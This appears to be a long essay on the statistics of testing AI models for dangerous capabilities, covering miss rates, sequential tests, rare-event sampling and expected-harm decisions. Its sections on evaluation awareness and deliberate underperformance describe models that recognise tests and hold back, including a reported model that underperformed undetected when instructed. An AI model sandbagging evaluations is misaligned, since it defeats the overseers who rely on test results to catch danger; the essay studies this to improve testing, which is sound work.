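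Testers can choose which clean prompts to try again. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the first five attempts and used it to rank the clean prompts by their wording and meaning. Of the top-ranked tenth for Qwen, 40.8% later failed. Picking the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. However, the automated judge of unsafe answers agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample.

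Even a large number of independent prompts bounds the capability rate only for the kind of prompt tested. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real user queries. Kaur acknowledges that ordinary queries are a poor stand-in for an attacker's, so the finding doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attacks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* examines when a finite set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. It shows that, for guarantees that must hold in several environments at once, the number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

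### Stopping before the planned end

Attempts at a long hacking task can be expensive, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. Testers choose a dangerous rate *p*₀ and a lower, acceptable rate *p*₁, and keep a running score. Each failure by the model adds ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] to the score. Each success adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀), which is negative.

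*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* gives Wald's two boundaries. The testers pass the model if the score rises to ln[(1 − β)/α] and flag it if the score falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. They keep testing while the score is between the two. These boundaries hold the miss rate to about α and the false alarm rate to about β.

For example, let *p*₀ be 1%, *p*₁ 0.1%, α 5% and β 10%. Each failure raises the score by 0.009 and each success lowers it by 2.3, so one success cancels about 254 failures. A success within the first six attempts flags the model immediately. A model that never succeeds passes after 320 attempts, about 32% fewer than the 473 needed by a fixed-size test that meets the same two limits.

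Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report an average saving of up to 40% in attempts, but no stopping rule can shorten a clean run below 299 attempts if the test must keep the miss rate at 5% for a 1% threshold. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would complete 298 attempts without a success slightly more than 5% of the time. The savings come from stopping early when successes occur and from avoiding the extra attempts that a fixed-size test needs to tolerate one or two successes.

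Savings are larger when the event isn't rare. *AgentAssay* (2026), which checks whether an AI agent's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, calculates that a sequential test needs 52 trials on average when the rate hasn't dropped, compared with about 109 for a fixed-size test. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) proves that the average saving grows as the limits on error become stricter.

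### Searching for rare successes

Detecting a failure that occurs at rate ε by direct testing takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) started the current work on testing learned systems with fewer attempts. It gives the example of a car company for which one accident would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles. Even that would be too few for most purposes, because a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a crash. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 million miles.

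Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and, in a typical case, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often during training. The researchers used those falls to train a network to predict which starting positions were risky, then tested the finished agent from the positions the network rated riskiest. In the median case, it fell after 33 episodes. In simulated driving, the same approach found crashes in about 1/200 as many episodes as random testing.

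A search of this kind finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Importance sampling does both. Testers draw risky situations more often than they would normally occur, then weight each failure by the situation's normal probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 situations is normally risky, and the testers raise that share to half. A failure in a risky situation then has a weight of 0.0002. If 30 of 100 tests end in such failures, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.0002 / 100, or 6 in 100,000. But a failure in an ordinary situation has a weight of about 2, because the testers have made ordinary situations half as common. One such failure would raise the estimate to about 2%. If the testers have misjudged which situations are risky, most test runs will greatly underestimate the failure rate and a few will greatly overestimate it.

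The estimate is still correct on average if the testers leave some chance of drawing every situation in which the system can fail. The method of Uesato and colleagues is efficient only if weaker versions of the agent also fail in ways related to those of the final one. This seems reasonable for failures such as falling over. It is more doubtful for a new capability, because earlier versions of the model may never have succeeded, in which case the testers would have nothing to learn from.

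Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to language models. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and reweight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Finding no harmful answers in 500 direct samples would only have put the rate below 0.6%. The unsafe version must be able to write every harmful answer the original could, so Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model back in.

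A short test can miss harmful answers that appear only after many tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. It pauses the original model partway through its answers, copies the answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event and drops some of the others, adjusting their weights to keep the total probability the same. The estimates are correct on average, no matter how poorly the method predicts which answers will lead to the event. For an event with a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best variants of the method were about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

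The same experiment shows that a method can be correct on average and still mislead in a single run. When Liu and colleagues sorted partial answers at random, 91.2% of their runs returned an estimate of exactly zero, and the remaining runs offset these with estimates that were much too high. A developer who ran the method once would very probably have seen no dangerous result.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found the same problem when estimating rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small language models. Methods that looked for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the rate as zero. Parulekar and Liu instead searched the model's internal activations in stages. If one activation in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, six stages are enough to estimate a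 rate of one in a million.

The estimate relies on an assumption about how the activations are normally distributed across inputs, and is biased if that assumption is wrong. Another method, which tended to overestimate rates, did better under scoring rules that heavily penalised underestimates. Someone who mainly wants to avoid misses might therefore prefer the more biased method.

These methods would be harder to use on the capabilities that matter most. Most of them need access to a model's internals, which outside testers may not have. They also need a quick way to tell whether an attempt is going well. An automated judge can score a paragraph in moments, but partial progress in a week-long laboratory project or a network attack is harder to measure. Testers might be able to measure progress in an attack by counting completed steps, as AISI does in its simulated attacks.

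### The limit in software reliability

Engineers met this problem decades earlier in the software that flies aircraft. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs. Models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix bugs still required too much testing. Littlewood and Strigini argued the same that year, and Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest".

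One proposed solution was to have separate teams each write a version of a program and to have the versions check one another. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, because confirming it would require observing coincident failures, which are too rare to observe.

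Combining AI tests raises the same difficulty. Two tests that each miss 1% of dangerous models would together miss only 0.01% if their misses were independent, but a capability that is hard to draw out in one test may well be hard to draw out in the other. Rare-event sampling also uses assumptions in place of attempts. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, and Liu and colleagues checked theirs on the 1-in-80,000 event against about a million. The method is most needed for rates far too low to measure by direct sampling, but there the assumptions are hardest to check and a tester has to trust that the method still works.

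## Why the miss rate depends on the model and the testers

The clean-run formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, uses the capability rate under the test's conditions. An attacker with better tools and more patience than the testers might get a higher rate from the same model. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, so the difference between the two rates is called the elicitation gap.

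Suppose a model would succeed in 1% of attempts for a skilled attacker but only 0.2% for the testers. A 299-attempt test would then miss the capability 55% of the time instead of 5%. If the testers knew about the gap, they could get back to 5% by making 1,497 attempts. But if their set-up makes success impossible, perhaps because a tool the model needs is broken, no number of attempts will help.

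### Refusals that hide what a model knows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as "a lower bound", for much the same reasons that AISI gave about its Zero Energy results. The testers' choices mattered a lot in one of the biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in making a biological threat. OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' consensus score, as a warning sign. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%.

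Counting refusals as correct is deliberately pessimistic. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores. OpenAI's two figures would correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the warning line. Counting refusals as correct doesn't always move a score across the line. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, it raised the model's score from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the 54% line. For the most severe biological capabilities, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which avoids the problem of refusals.

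### A floor under the miss rate

Let *s* be the probability that a dangerous model underperforms in every attempt of a test. The cause could be a faulty set-up, or a model that recognises the test and holds back. Either way, the run is certain to be clean. With probability 1 − *s* nothing of the kind happens, and the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ as before. Together these give

miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

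For a capability rate of 1%, the results are:

| Chance *s* of underperforming throughout | Miss rate with 299 attempts | Attempts needed for a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 299 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 320 |
| 2% | 6.9% | 347 |
| 4% | 8.8% | 455 |
| 5% | 9.7% | no number is enough |

More attempts shrink only the second term of the formula, so the miss rate never falls below *s*. If *s* is 2%, a test with a million attempts still misses 2% of dangerous models.

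Testers can make up for occasional underperformance by running more attempts, but not when the model underperforms in every attempt. If it held back in a random 2% of attempts, its capability rate would fall only from 1% to 0.98%, and the 299-attempt test would miss the capability 5.3% of the time. If it held back in a random half of its attempts, testers would need twice as many, 598 instead of 299.

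The floor matters most for procedures with low claimed miss rates. In the running example, procedure A misses 5% of catastrophic models and procedure B misses 0.1%. If those figures ignore a 2% chance that a model underperforms throughout, the true miss rates are 6.9% for A and 2.1% for B. B's advantage drops from a factor of fifty to about three, and A no longer meets a 5% limit. A claimed miss rate of 0.1% is credible only if there is some reason to think that *s* is even smaller.

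### What developers report about models that recognise tests

Testers can't determine *s* from a clean run, but developers now publish rates of evaluation awareness, which is how often a model seems to notice that it is in a test. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions and had newer models produce the final turn in a simulated workspace. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions, which involved several models, was 0.76%.

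Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

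Those percentages cover only what a model writes down. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", and it reported significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that the company also looked at internal activations, which suggested that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. Different measures can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, notes that verbalized awareness was higher in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos, while data from Anthropic's Petri tests suggested the opposite.

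None of these percentages is a suitable value for *s*, because they are rates per sample, whereas *s* is the chance that underperformance affects a whole test. They also come mostly from tests of how models behave, and a model that recognises a capability test may still do its best. In OpenAI's coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown signs of awareness, so awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

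OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so undetected. Testers who look for signs of underperformance and find none therefore have not shown that *s* is small, although the finding doesn't show that the model underperforms without being instructed to.

### Two elicitation rates

A more direct approach is to measure how often the whole procedure works. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate isn't a property of the model alone, because it also depends on how testers elicit and score the answers, among other things. Kaur therefore describes a procedure by two elicitation rates. The rate *q*₁ is the probability that the procedure elicits the harmful result from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ is the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. After *n* independent clean runs of the procedure, the odds that the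 model is dangerous are multiplied by

((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, one clean run cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 9. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to provide as much evidence, if a dangerous model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000.

If *q*₀ is also 90%, the fraction is 1 and a clean run provides no evidence. This could happen if the scoring rule counted any alarming answer as a success, including useless ones that almost every model gives. The red team could truthfully report a 90% success rate against dangerous models, but it would fail just as often against acceptable ones. With *q*₀ at 85%, five clean runs cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than a single clean run does with *q*₀ at 10%. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the point and did not measure them.

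A "run" here is a whole campaign, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has completed one run. An independent run has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate run.

Campaign results are not independent if a model can underperform in every campaign. With a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, five clean independent campaigns would cut the odds of danger by a factor of about 59,000. If a dangerous model has a 2% chance of holding back throughout, the factor is only about 30. The evidence of safety is then strongest after three clean campaigns and weakens with each further one. This happens because an acceptable model has a 10% chance of a false alarm in each campaign,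 so it is unlikely to produce a very long clean record, while a model that holds back every time always produces one. After 37 clean campaigns, the record is about equally likely to come from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

### Positive controls

A procedure that never finds anything and a good procedure applied to a harmless model both produce clean runs. To tell them apart, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability. The procedure's success rate on that model estimates *q*₁. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost none report the resulting rate.

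A handful of control runs isn't enough. If the procedure finds the capability in 9 of 10 runs, the 95% lower limit for *q*₁ is only about 61%. With *q*₀ at 10%, testers could then only be confident that a clean run on the new model cuts the odds of danger by a factor of at least 2.3, rather than the 9 implied by the observed 90% detection rate. *q*₀ is harder to estimate, because testers need a model they already know is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for *q*₀ when there is no good estimate, which errs towards understating the evidence.

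The control must also resemble the model under test. A procedure might work well on a cooperative reference model but badly on one that recognises tests, and the measured *q*₁ would then be too high. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the worry about deliberate underperformance. For a capability that no model has yet shown, testers have to use a stand-in, such as a model with an easier version of the capability, and hope that the measured rate also applies to the real capability.

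### Detecting a crossed threshold over time

Testers examine a succession of models, so a capability that they miss in one model may turn up in the next. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this process. They place danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and let *r*(*y*) be the sensitivity of the tests at level *y*. A model can't set off tests for levels above its own. The testers' estimate of its danger is the highest level that any test detects, so if its true level is *y* and the danger threshold is *y**, the probability that they miss the crossing is

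exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y** to *y*.

When sensitivity is constant, the integral is the sensitivity multiplied by the distance past the threshold. It corresponds to *np* in the clean-run formula, which is close to exp(−*np*) when *p* is small.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at danger level 5 and compare a strong test suite with one that is a quarter as sensitive. Danger rises by one level per time step. Sensitivities of 2 for the strong suite and 0.5 for the weak one reproduce their results. In one scenario sensitivity stays constant, and in the other it falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The table gives the chance that testers still haven't detected that models have crossed the threshold by the time they reach level 10, and the average delay when testers do detect it.

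| | Strong suite | Weak suite |
|---|---|---|
| Constant sensitivity: never detected | under 0.01% | 8% |
| Constant sensitivity: average delay | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitivity falls above level 6: never detected | 9% | 41% |
| Sensitivity falls above level 6: average delay | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |

The weak suite's average delay gets shorter when its tests get worse, because the average leaves out crossings that nobody ever detects, and these become much more common. A regulator who tracked only the delay would think that testing had improved. If the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity falls, the chance of never detecting the crossing exceeds 80% for both suites, and the strong suite's extra sensitivity at lower levels does not help.

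Under this model, the tests are certain to miss a system exactly at the threshold, because it has no distance past the threshold and the integral is therefore zero. To meet a 5% limit, testers would have to raise the alarm at a lower warning level, set so that the integral from there to the threshold is at least 3. A warning level of 3.5 would be enough for the strong suite, but the weak suite would need one six units below the threshold, which is off the bottom of the scale.

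Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms and that a single number can describe danger. They did not fit the model to real tests, and they concluded that sensitivities would be hard to infer from the evaluations published by Apollo Research and METR, another testing organisation. The percentages are therefore illustrations, but the advice that follows from them seems sound. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a testing budget between tests near the level current models have reached and tests for more severe dangers. If testers spend only on the nearer tests, their estimate of danger falls further behind as models improve, but if they spend only on tests around a distant threshold, they get little sign that models are approaching it.

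## Expected harm: weighing misses by probability and severity

A developer who splits a testing budget between near and distant dangers still has to decide how much to spend on each. That depends on how likely each danger is and how much damage a miss would do, and a limit on the miss rate doesn't account for either. Expected harm combines both with a procedure's miss rates in a single figure, and the developer picks the procedure with the lowest expected harm.

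### Building the sum

The developer lists the states θ that a model could be in. Each state gets a prior probability π(θ) and a harm h(θ), which is the damage that would follow from releasing a model in that state. The operating characteristic supplies P(pass | θ), the chance that such a model gets through. Then

expected harm = Σ π(θ) × P(pass | θ) × h(θ), summed over all states.

For procedure A in the running example, models of limited danger add 0.09 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0045 to the expected harm, and catastrophic models add 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5. Safe models add nothing because they do no harm.

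| | From models of limited danger | From catastrophic models | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 0.0045 | 0.5 | 0.5045 |
| Procedure B | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Procedure C | 0.0009 | 6 | 6.0009 |

Releasing every model untested would have an expected harm of 10.09. B has the lowest expected harm, about 1/27 of A's. It misses twice as many models of limited danger as A does, which adds 0.0045 to expected harm, but its lower miss rate for catastrophic models reduces it by 0.49.

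The general version of this calculation also counts false alarms. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the standard definitions. A loss function measures how bad each action is in each state. A procedure's risk in a state is its average loss in that state over the test's possible results. Its Bayes risk is the average of those risks across states, weighted by the prior.

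Suppose that holding back a safe model causes a loss of *F* and holding back a dangerous one causes none. A's risk is then 0.1*F* if the model is safe, 0.05 if it is of limited danger and 50 if it is catastrophic, so its Bayes risk is 0.09*F* + 0.5045. B and C have the same 0.09*F* term, because all three procedures flag 10% of safe models, so the term doesn't affect the comparison. If B instead flagged 30% of safe models, its Bayes risk would rise by 0.18*F*, and A would be the better choice for *F* above about 2.7 units.

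This framework comes from Abraham Wald, who also devised the sequential test. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, stresses that Wald judged a procedure by its average performance over repeated samples, as Neyman and Pearson did. The miss rates in the sum are therefore the same ones that error control limits, but Wald's framework multiplies each error probability by the size of the loss. Manski argues that people should tolerate a given error probability less when the error would cause a larger loss, and that Neyman-Pearson theory does not account for this.

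The sum is only as accurate as the miss rates used to calculate it. A 2% chance that a model underperforms throughout the test would raise B's expected harm from 0.019 to 0.22 and A's from 0.50 to 0.70.

### The decision after the test

Once the results are in, the developer has to decide what to do about one model. This is the same problem as choosing a whole procedure in advance. The Bayes risk adds up the expected losses from every possible test result, and what the developer does after one result has no effect on the others. The developer therefore minimises the total by taking the action with the lower expected loss after each result.

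Take the simple case of one dangerous state and one acceptable state, and let *L* be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the model has an expected cost of P(danger | data) times the cost of a miss. Holding it back has an expected cost of P(acceptable | data) times the cost of a false alarm. Releasing is at least as good when

P(danger | data) / P(acceptable | data) ≤ 1/*L*.

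The left-hand side is the posterior odds of danger, which equal the prior odds *O*₀ multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. Dividing by *O*₀ gives the strength of evidence that the developer needs. The likelihood ratio has to be at or below

τ = 1/(*L* × *O*₀).

This is where Kaur gets the τ in the formula for the lowest rate a test can usefully address. In Kaur's example, the regulator's *L* is 100 and the prior odds are even, so τ is 1/100. If an acceptable model succeeds half as often as a dangerous one, a clean run justifies release after 915 attempts for a dangerous rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%. Kaur considers the shortest run well within current practice and the longest out of reach. All three runs would be shorter if the prior probability that the model is dangerous were lower.

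These figures are easy to misuse as test lengths. An acceptable model with a success rate of 0.5% would complete 915 attempts without a success only about 1% of the time, so a regulator who required zero successes would hold back 99% of such models. The formula for τ allows some successes. One success roughly doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, and about 138 further failures cancel that increase. In a test of 3,000 attempts, up to 15 successes would still justify release, and the acceptable model would pass about 57% of the time.

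A common shortcut is to estimate the unknown quantity and then act as if the estimate were exactly right. Manski calls this "as-if optimization" and objects that its convenience is no evidence that it leads to good decisions. It would work badly when a test produces no successes. The natural estimate of the capability rate is then zero, whether the testers made ten thousand attempts or one, so a developer who acted on the estimate would release the model after a single failed attempt.

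When there are several dangerous states, one value of *L* is not enough, and the developer must compare the total expected harm of release with the loss from holding the model back. In the running example, a model that passes procedure A has a 0.06% chance of being catastrophic, and releasing it has an expected harm of 0.62. For a model that passes B, those figures are about 0.0012% and 0.023. For one that passes C, they are 0.73% and 7.3. If the loss from an unnecessary delay is below 7.4 units, the developer should hold the model back even though it passed C.

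### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

A test wastes money if no result could change the developer's decision. The value of information is the expected loss from the best decision without the test, minus the expected loss when the developer makes the best decision for each test result. Before subtracting the cost of testing, this value can't be negative, because the developer can ignore the result.

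Without a test, the developer in the example can either release every model, at an expected loss of 10.09, or hold every model back, at an expected loss of 0.9*F*. The benefit of a test therefore depends on *F*.

| | A false alarm costs 1 unit | A false alarm costs 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision without a test | Hold back (loss 0.90) | Release (loss 10.09) |
| Value of procedure A | 0.31 | 7.79 |
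| Value of procedure B | 0.79 | 8.27 |
| Value of procedure C | 0 | 2.29 |
| Value of a perfect test | 0.90 | 10.09 |

Test C has no value when false alarms do little harm. When they do a lot of harm, the developer would release every model if there were no test, so using C, which catches 40% of catastrophic models, is much better than not testing.

The developer should then subtract the money spent on the test and the losses from delay while it runs. Every model has to wait for its results, so most of the delay falls on the 90% that are safe. B is worth 0.4855 units more than A in both columns, which is the difference between their expected harms. If B's expense and delay losses exceed A's by more than that, perhaps because B needs months of expert time, A is the better choice even though it lets through more harm.

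The same reasoning can set the length of a test. Suppose that 1% of models succeed at a catastrophic task in 1% of attempts, that the rest never do, and that releasing one of the 1% does 1,000 units of harm. If the developer releases a model only if it fails all *n* attempts, the expected harm is 10 × 0.99ⁿ. The first attempt removes 0.1 units of expected harm, and the 299th removes 0.005. A developer who fixes the number of attempts in advance should add attempts until the next one would cost more than the harm it removes. If each attempt costs the equivalent of 0.005 units of harm, the developer should run 299 attempts, which gives a 5% miss rate. If each costs 0.001 units, the developer should run 459, which gives a 1% miss rate. The best miss rate therefore depends on the cost of an attempt, and in this example it is 5% only when that cost is about 0.005 units.

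### Wald's complete class theorem

People who reject priors will not want to choose a test by minimising expected loss, but they often choose from the same set of tests. With two fully specified states, the best test under the Neyman-Pearson lemma and the test that minimises expected loss both pass a model when the likelihood ratio is at or below a cutoff. Error control uses the cutoff that produces the miss rate α, and minimising expected loss uses τ.

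Wald showed that a similar result holds much more generally. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A procedure is admissible if no available procedure dominates it. Avoiding dominated procedures is about the only advice in this field that everybody accepts, because it requires no view on which states are likely.

None of A, B and C dominates another, and none dominates a hypothetical fourth procedure that has the same false alarm rate and passes 4% of models of limited danger and 40% of catastrophic ones. But a developer could toss a coin for each model to choose between A and C. This mixture would pass 3% of models of limited danger and 32.5% of catastrophic ones, so the fourth procedure is inadmissible once mixtures are allowed.

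A complete class theorem links admissibility to priors. Duanmu and Roy give the simplest case, with finitely many states and finite losses. Every admissible procedure then minimises Bayes risk for some prior, and every procedure that minimises Bayes risk for a prior that gives every state positive probability is admissible. The argument represents each procedure as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the various states. Mixtures of procedures fill in the space between the points, so the set is convex, and the admissible procedures lie along its lower edge. A straight line (a plane, with more states) passes through any point on that edge with the whole set on one side, and the slope of the line gives the prior.

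Because A is admissible, the theorem guarantees that some prior favours it, though it may be a prior that nobody holds. With harms of 1 and 1,000, A has the lowest expected harm of the three if catastrophic models are between about 980 and 13,750 times as rare as models of limited danger. A developer who picks A because it meets a 5% limit makes the same choice as someone who believes catastrophic models are that rare and minimises expected harm. In the running example, however, they are only nine times as rare, which is far below that range.

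The theorem needs extra conditions when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) explain in *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* that if the set of states is not compact or the risks are not continuous, some problems have admissible procedures that are not optimal for any prior. In many such problems, the admissible procedures are still limits of sequences of Bayes procedures. Capability rates are easier to handle than most unknowns, because the interval from 0 to 1 is compact and the chance of a clean run changes smoothly with the rate. But if the developer treats harm as zero just below a threshold and enormous just above it, the risk jumps at the threshold and the continuity condition fails.

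Duanmu and colleagues also point out that a procedure can minimise Bayes risk and still be inadmissible. If C were improved to miss 30% of catastrophic models instead of 60%, with no other change, the new version would dominate the old one. But a developer who gave catastrophic models zero probability would calculate the same Bayes risk for both and might keep the old one. Giving every state at least a small probability prevents this, which is a good argument against treating any danger as impossible.

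Admissibility is a weak requirement. Holding back every model without testing it is admissible if every real test could miss a dangerous model, because only a procedure that never misses could dominate it. So the theorem rules out bad tests, but evaluators must choose among the rest on other grounds.

### Inductive risk

Some philosophers argue that the consequences of error matter even earlier, when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reviews this debate for economists. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner wrote in 1953 that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Carl Hempel held that such a standard has no clear meaning until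 somebody assigns values to the possible outcomes, including the mistaken ones.

Heather Douglas applied the argument to animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. A significance level that produces too many false positives makes dioxins look more harmful than they are and leads to overregulation, while one that produces too many false negatives leads to underregulation. She concluded that whoever sets the level should consider both consequences.

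The formula for τ supports this. If acceptable models never succeed, 299 clean attempts against a dangerous rate of 1% give a likelihood ratio of 0.05. Releasing the model at that point makes sense only if *L* × *O*₀ is at most 20. That fits someone who starts from even odds and considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or someone who starts from odds of 1 to 99 and considers a miss about 2,000 times as bad. A tester who follows the 5% convention may never have thought about either number, but by releasing the model they implicitly judge that the product is at most 20.

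Conventional error rates seem harder to justify when the null hypothesis is that the model has no dangerous capability. Manski notes that researchers usually fix the Type I error rate at 5% and accept a Type II rate of 10% to 20%, and that these figures have no basis in the theory of testing. Here the convention allows a miss rate two to four times the false-alarm rate, which few people would choose if they compared the harm from each error.

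Manski accepts that values matter but thinks that Rudner and Hempel assumed too much, because a decision maker whose evidence fits several hypotheses doesn't have to accept one of them. She can choose an action that does reasonably well across all of them, either by averaging over a prior or by using a method that needs no prior, such as minimising the largest regret. That seems right about release decisions. A developer can add safeguards because a model might be dangerous without first concluding that it is. Manski's approach doesn't remove values from the testing itself, though, because somebody still has to decide whether to run 299 attempts or 2,995.

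### Spanos's objection

Spanos (2016), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, wants to keep losses out of statistical inference. He argues that a loss function brings in information that doesn't come from the data, and that it has nothing to do with learning which state is true. He borrows an example in which a company scientist studies the effects of a new drug. The scientist, the company and the government may each act differently on the findings because they stand to lose different things, but the evidence about the drug is the same for all three.

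This reflects a distinction between deciding that something is the case and deciding to do something, which Spanos traces through Fisher, John Tukey and Ian Hacking. Tukey thought that scientists should reach conclusions by considering the evidence carefully, without regard to the consequences of particular actions.

Spanos also complains that priors and losses are interchangeable. Multiplying the harm in a state by ten has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its probability by ten, so B would beat A by the same margin if only 0.1% of models were catastrophic and each did 10,000 units of harm. This is convenient for choosing a test, because two people can disagree about both numbers and still agree on B. But it also makes the choice less transparent, because a developer who reports only which test came out best hasn't revealed whether it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or thinks one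 wouldn't be very harmful.

The argument fails on Spanos's own terms as an objection to using expected harm for release decisions. He concedes that losses belong in acceptance sampling, where a manufacturer decides whether to ship a batch of nuts and bolts, and even says the Neyman-Pearson practice of fixing one error rate in advance seems irrelevant there. A release test is also an acceptance procedure. But a manufacturer knows roughly what a returned box of bolts costs, whereas the harm from a catastrophic model is a guess. Spanos quotes David Cox's warning that the main difficulty may lie in formulating the inputs rather than in combining them.

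The objection is stronger when applied to how testers report results. Suppose testers make 500 attempts with no successes, where the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is zero. The likelihood ratio is 0.0066, and from even odds the posterior odds of danger are about 1 to 152. A developer with an *L* of 100 should then release the model, but a regulator with an *L* of 1,000 should not. Reporting that the capability has been "ruled out" would favour the developer's decision without giving the regulator the reason. Both can use a report that gives the number of attempts, the successes and the likelihood ratio. Losses should therefore inform the design of the test and the decisions based on it, but Spanos is right to keep them out of the statement of what the testers found.

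He is also right that a flexible loss function is easy to abuse. In his example, a manufacturer knows that the buyer inspects only the first and last boxes of an order. It can then pick a loss function that depends only on those two boxes and call the resulting estimate optimal. A developer could similarly count lawsuits and lost customers as the harm from a miss and leave out the damage to everyone else. Before accepting a claim that a procedure minimises expected harm, a regulator should ask which harms were counted and who would suffer them.

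## Cases in which error control favours the more harmful procedure

### Equal limits for unequal harms

A regulator who enforces a 5% limit on misses has to accept procedure A and reject procedure B, even though A's expected harm is about 27 times B's.

The priors in this example are invented, but A has the lower expected loss only if catastrophic models are more than 980 times as rare as models of limited danger. B also does better without a prior if the procedures are compared by their largest expected loss in any one state, which is 50 units for A (5% of 1,000) and 1 for B.

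The two standards conflict because a catastrophic model does much more harm than a model of limited danger. If each did 1 unit of harm, A's expected harm would be 0.005 and B's about 0.009, and both standards would favour A. With the example's priors, B has the lower expected harm once a catastrophic model does more than about 9 times as much harm as a limited one, and the example uses a ratio of 1,000.

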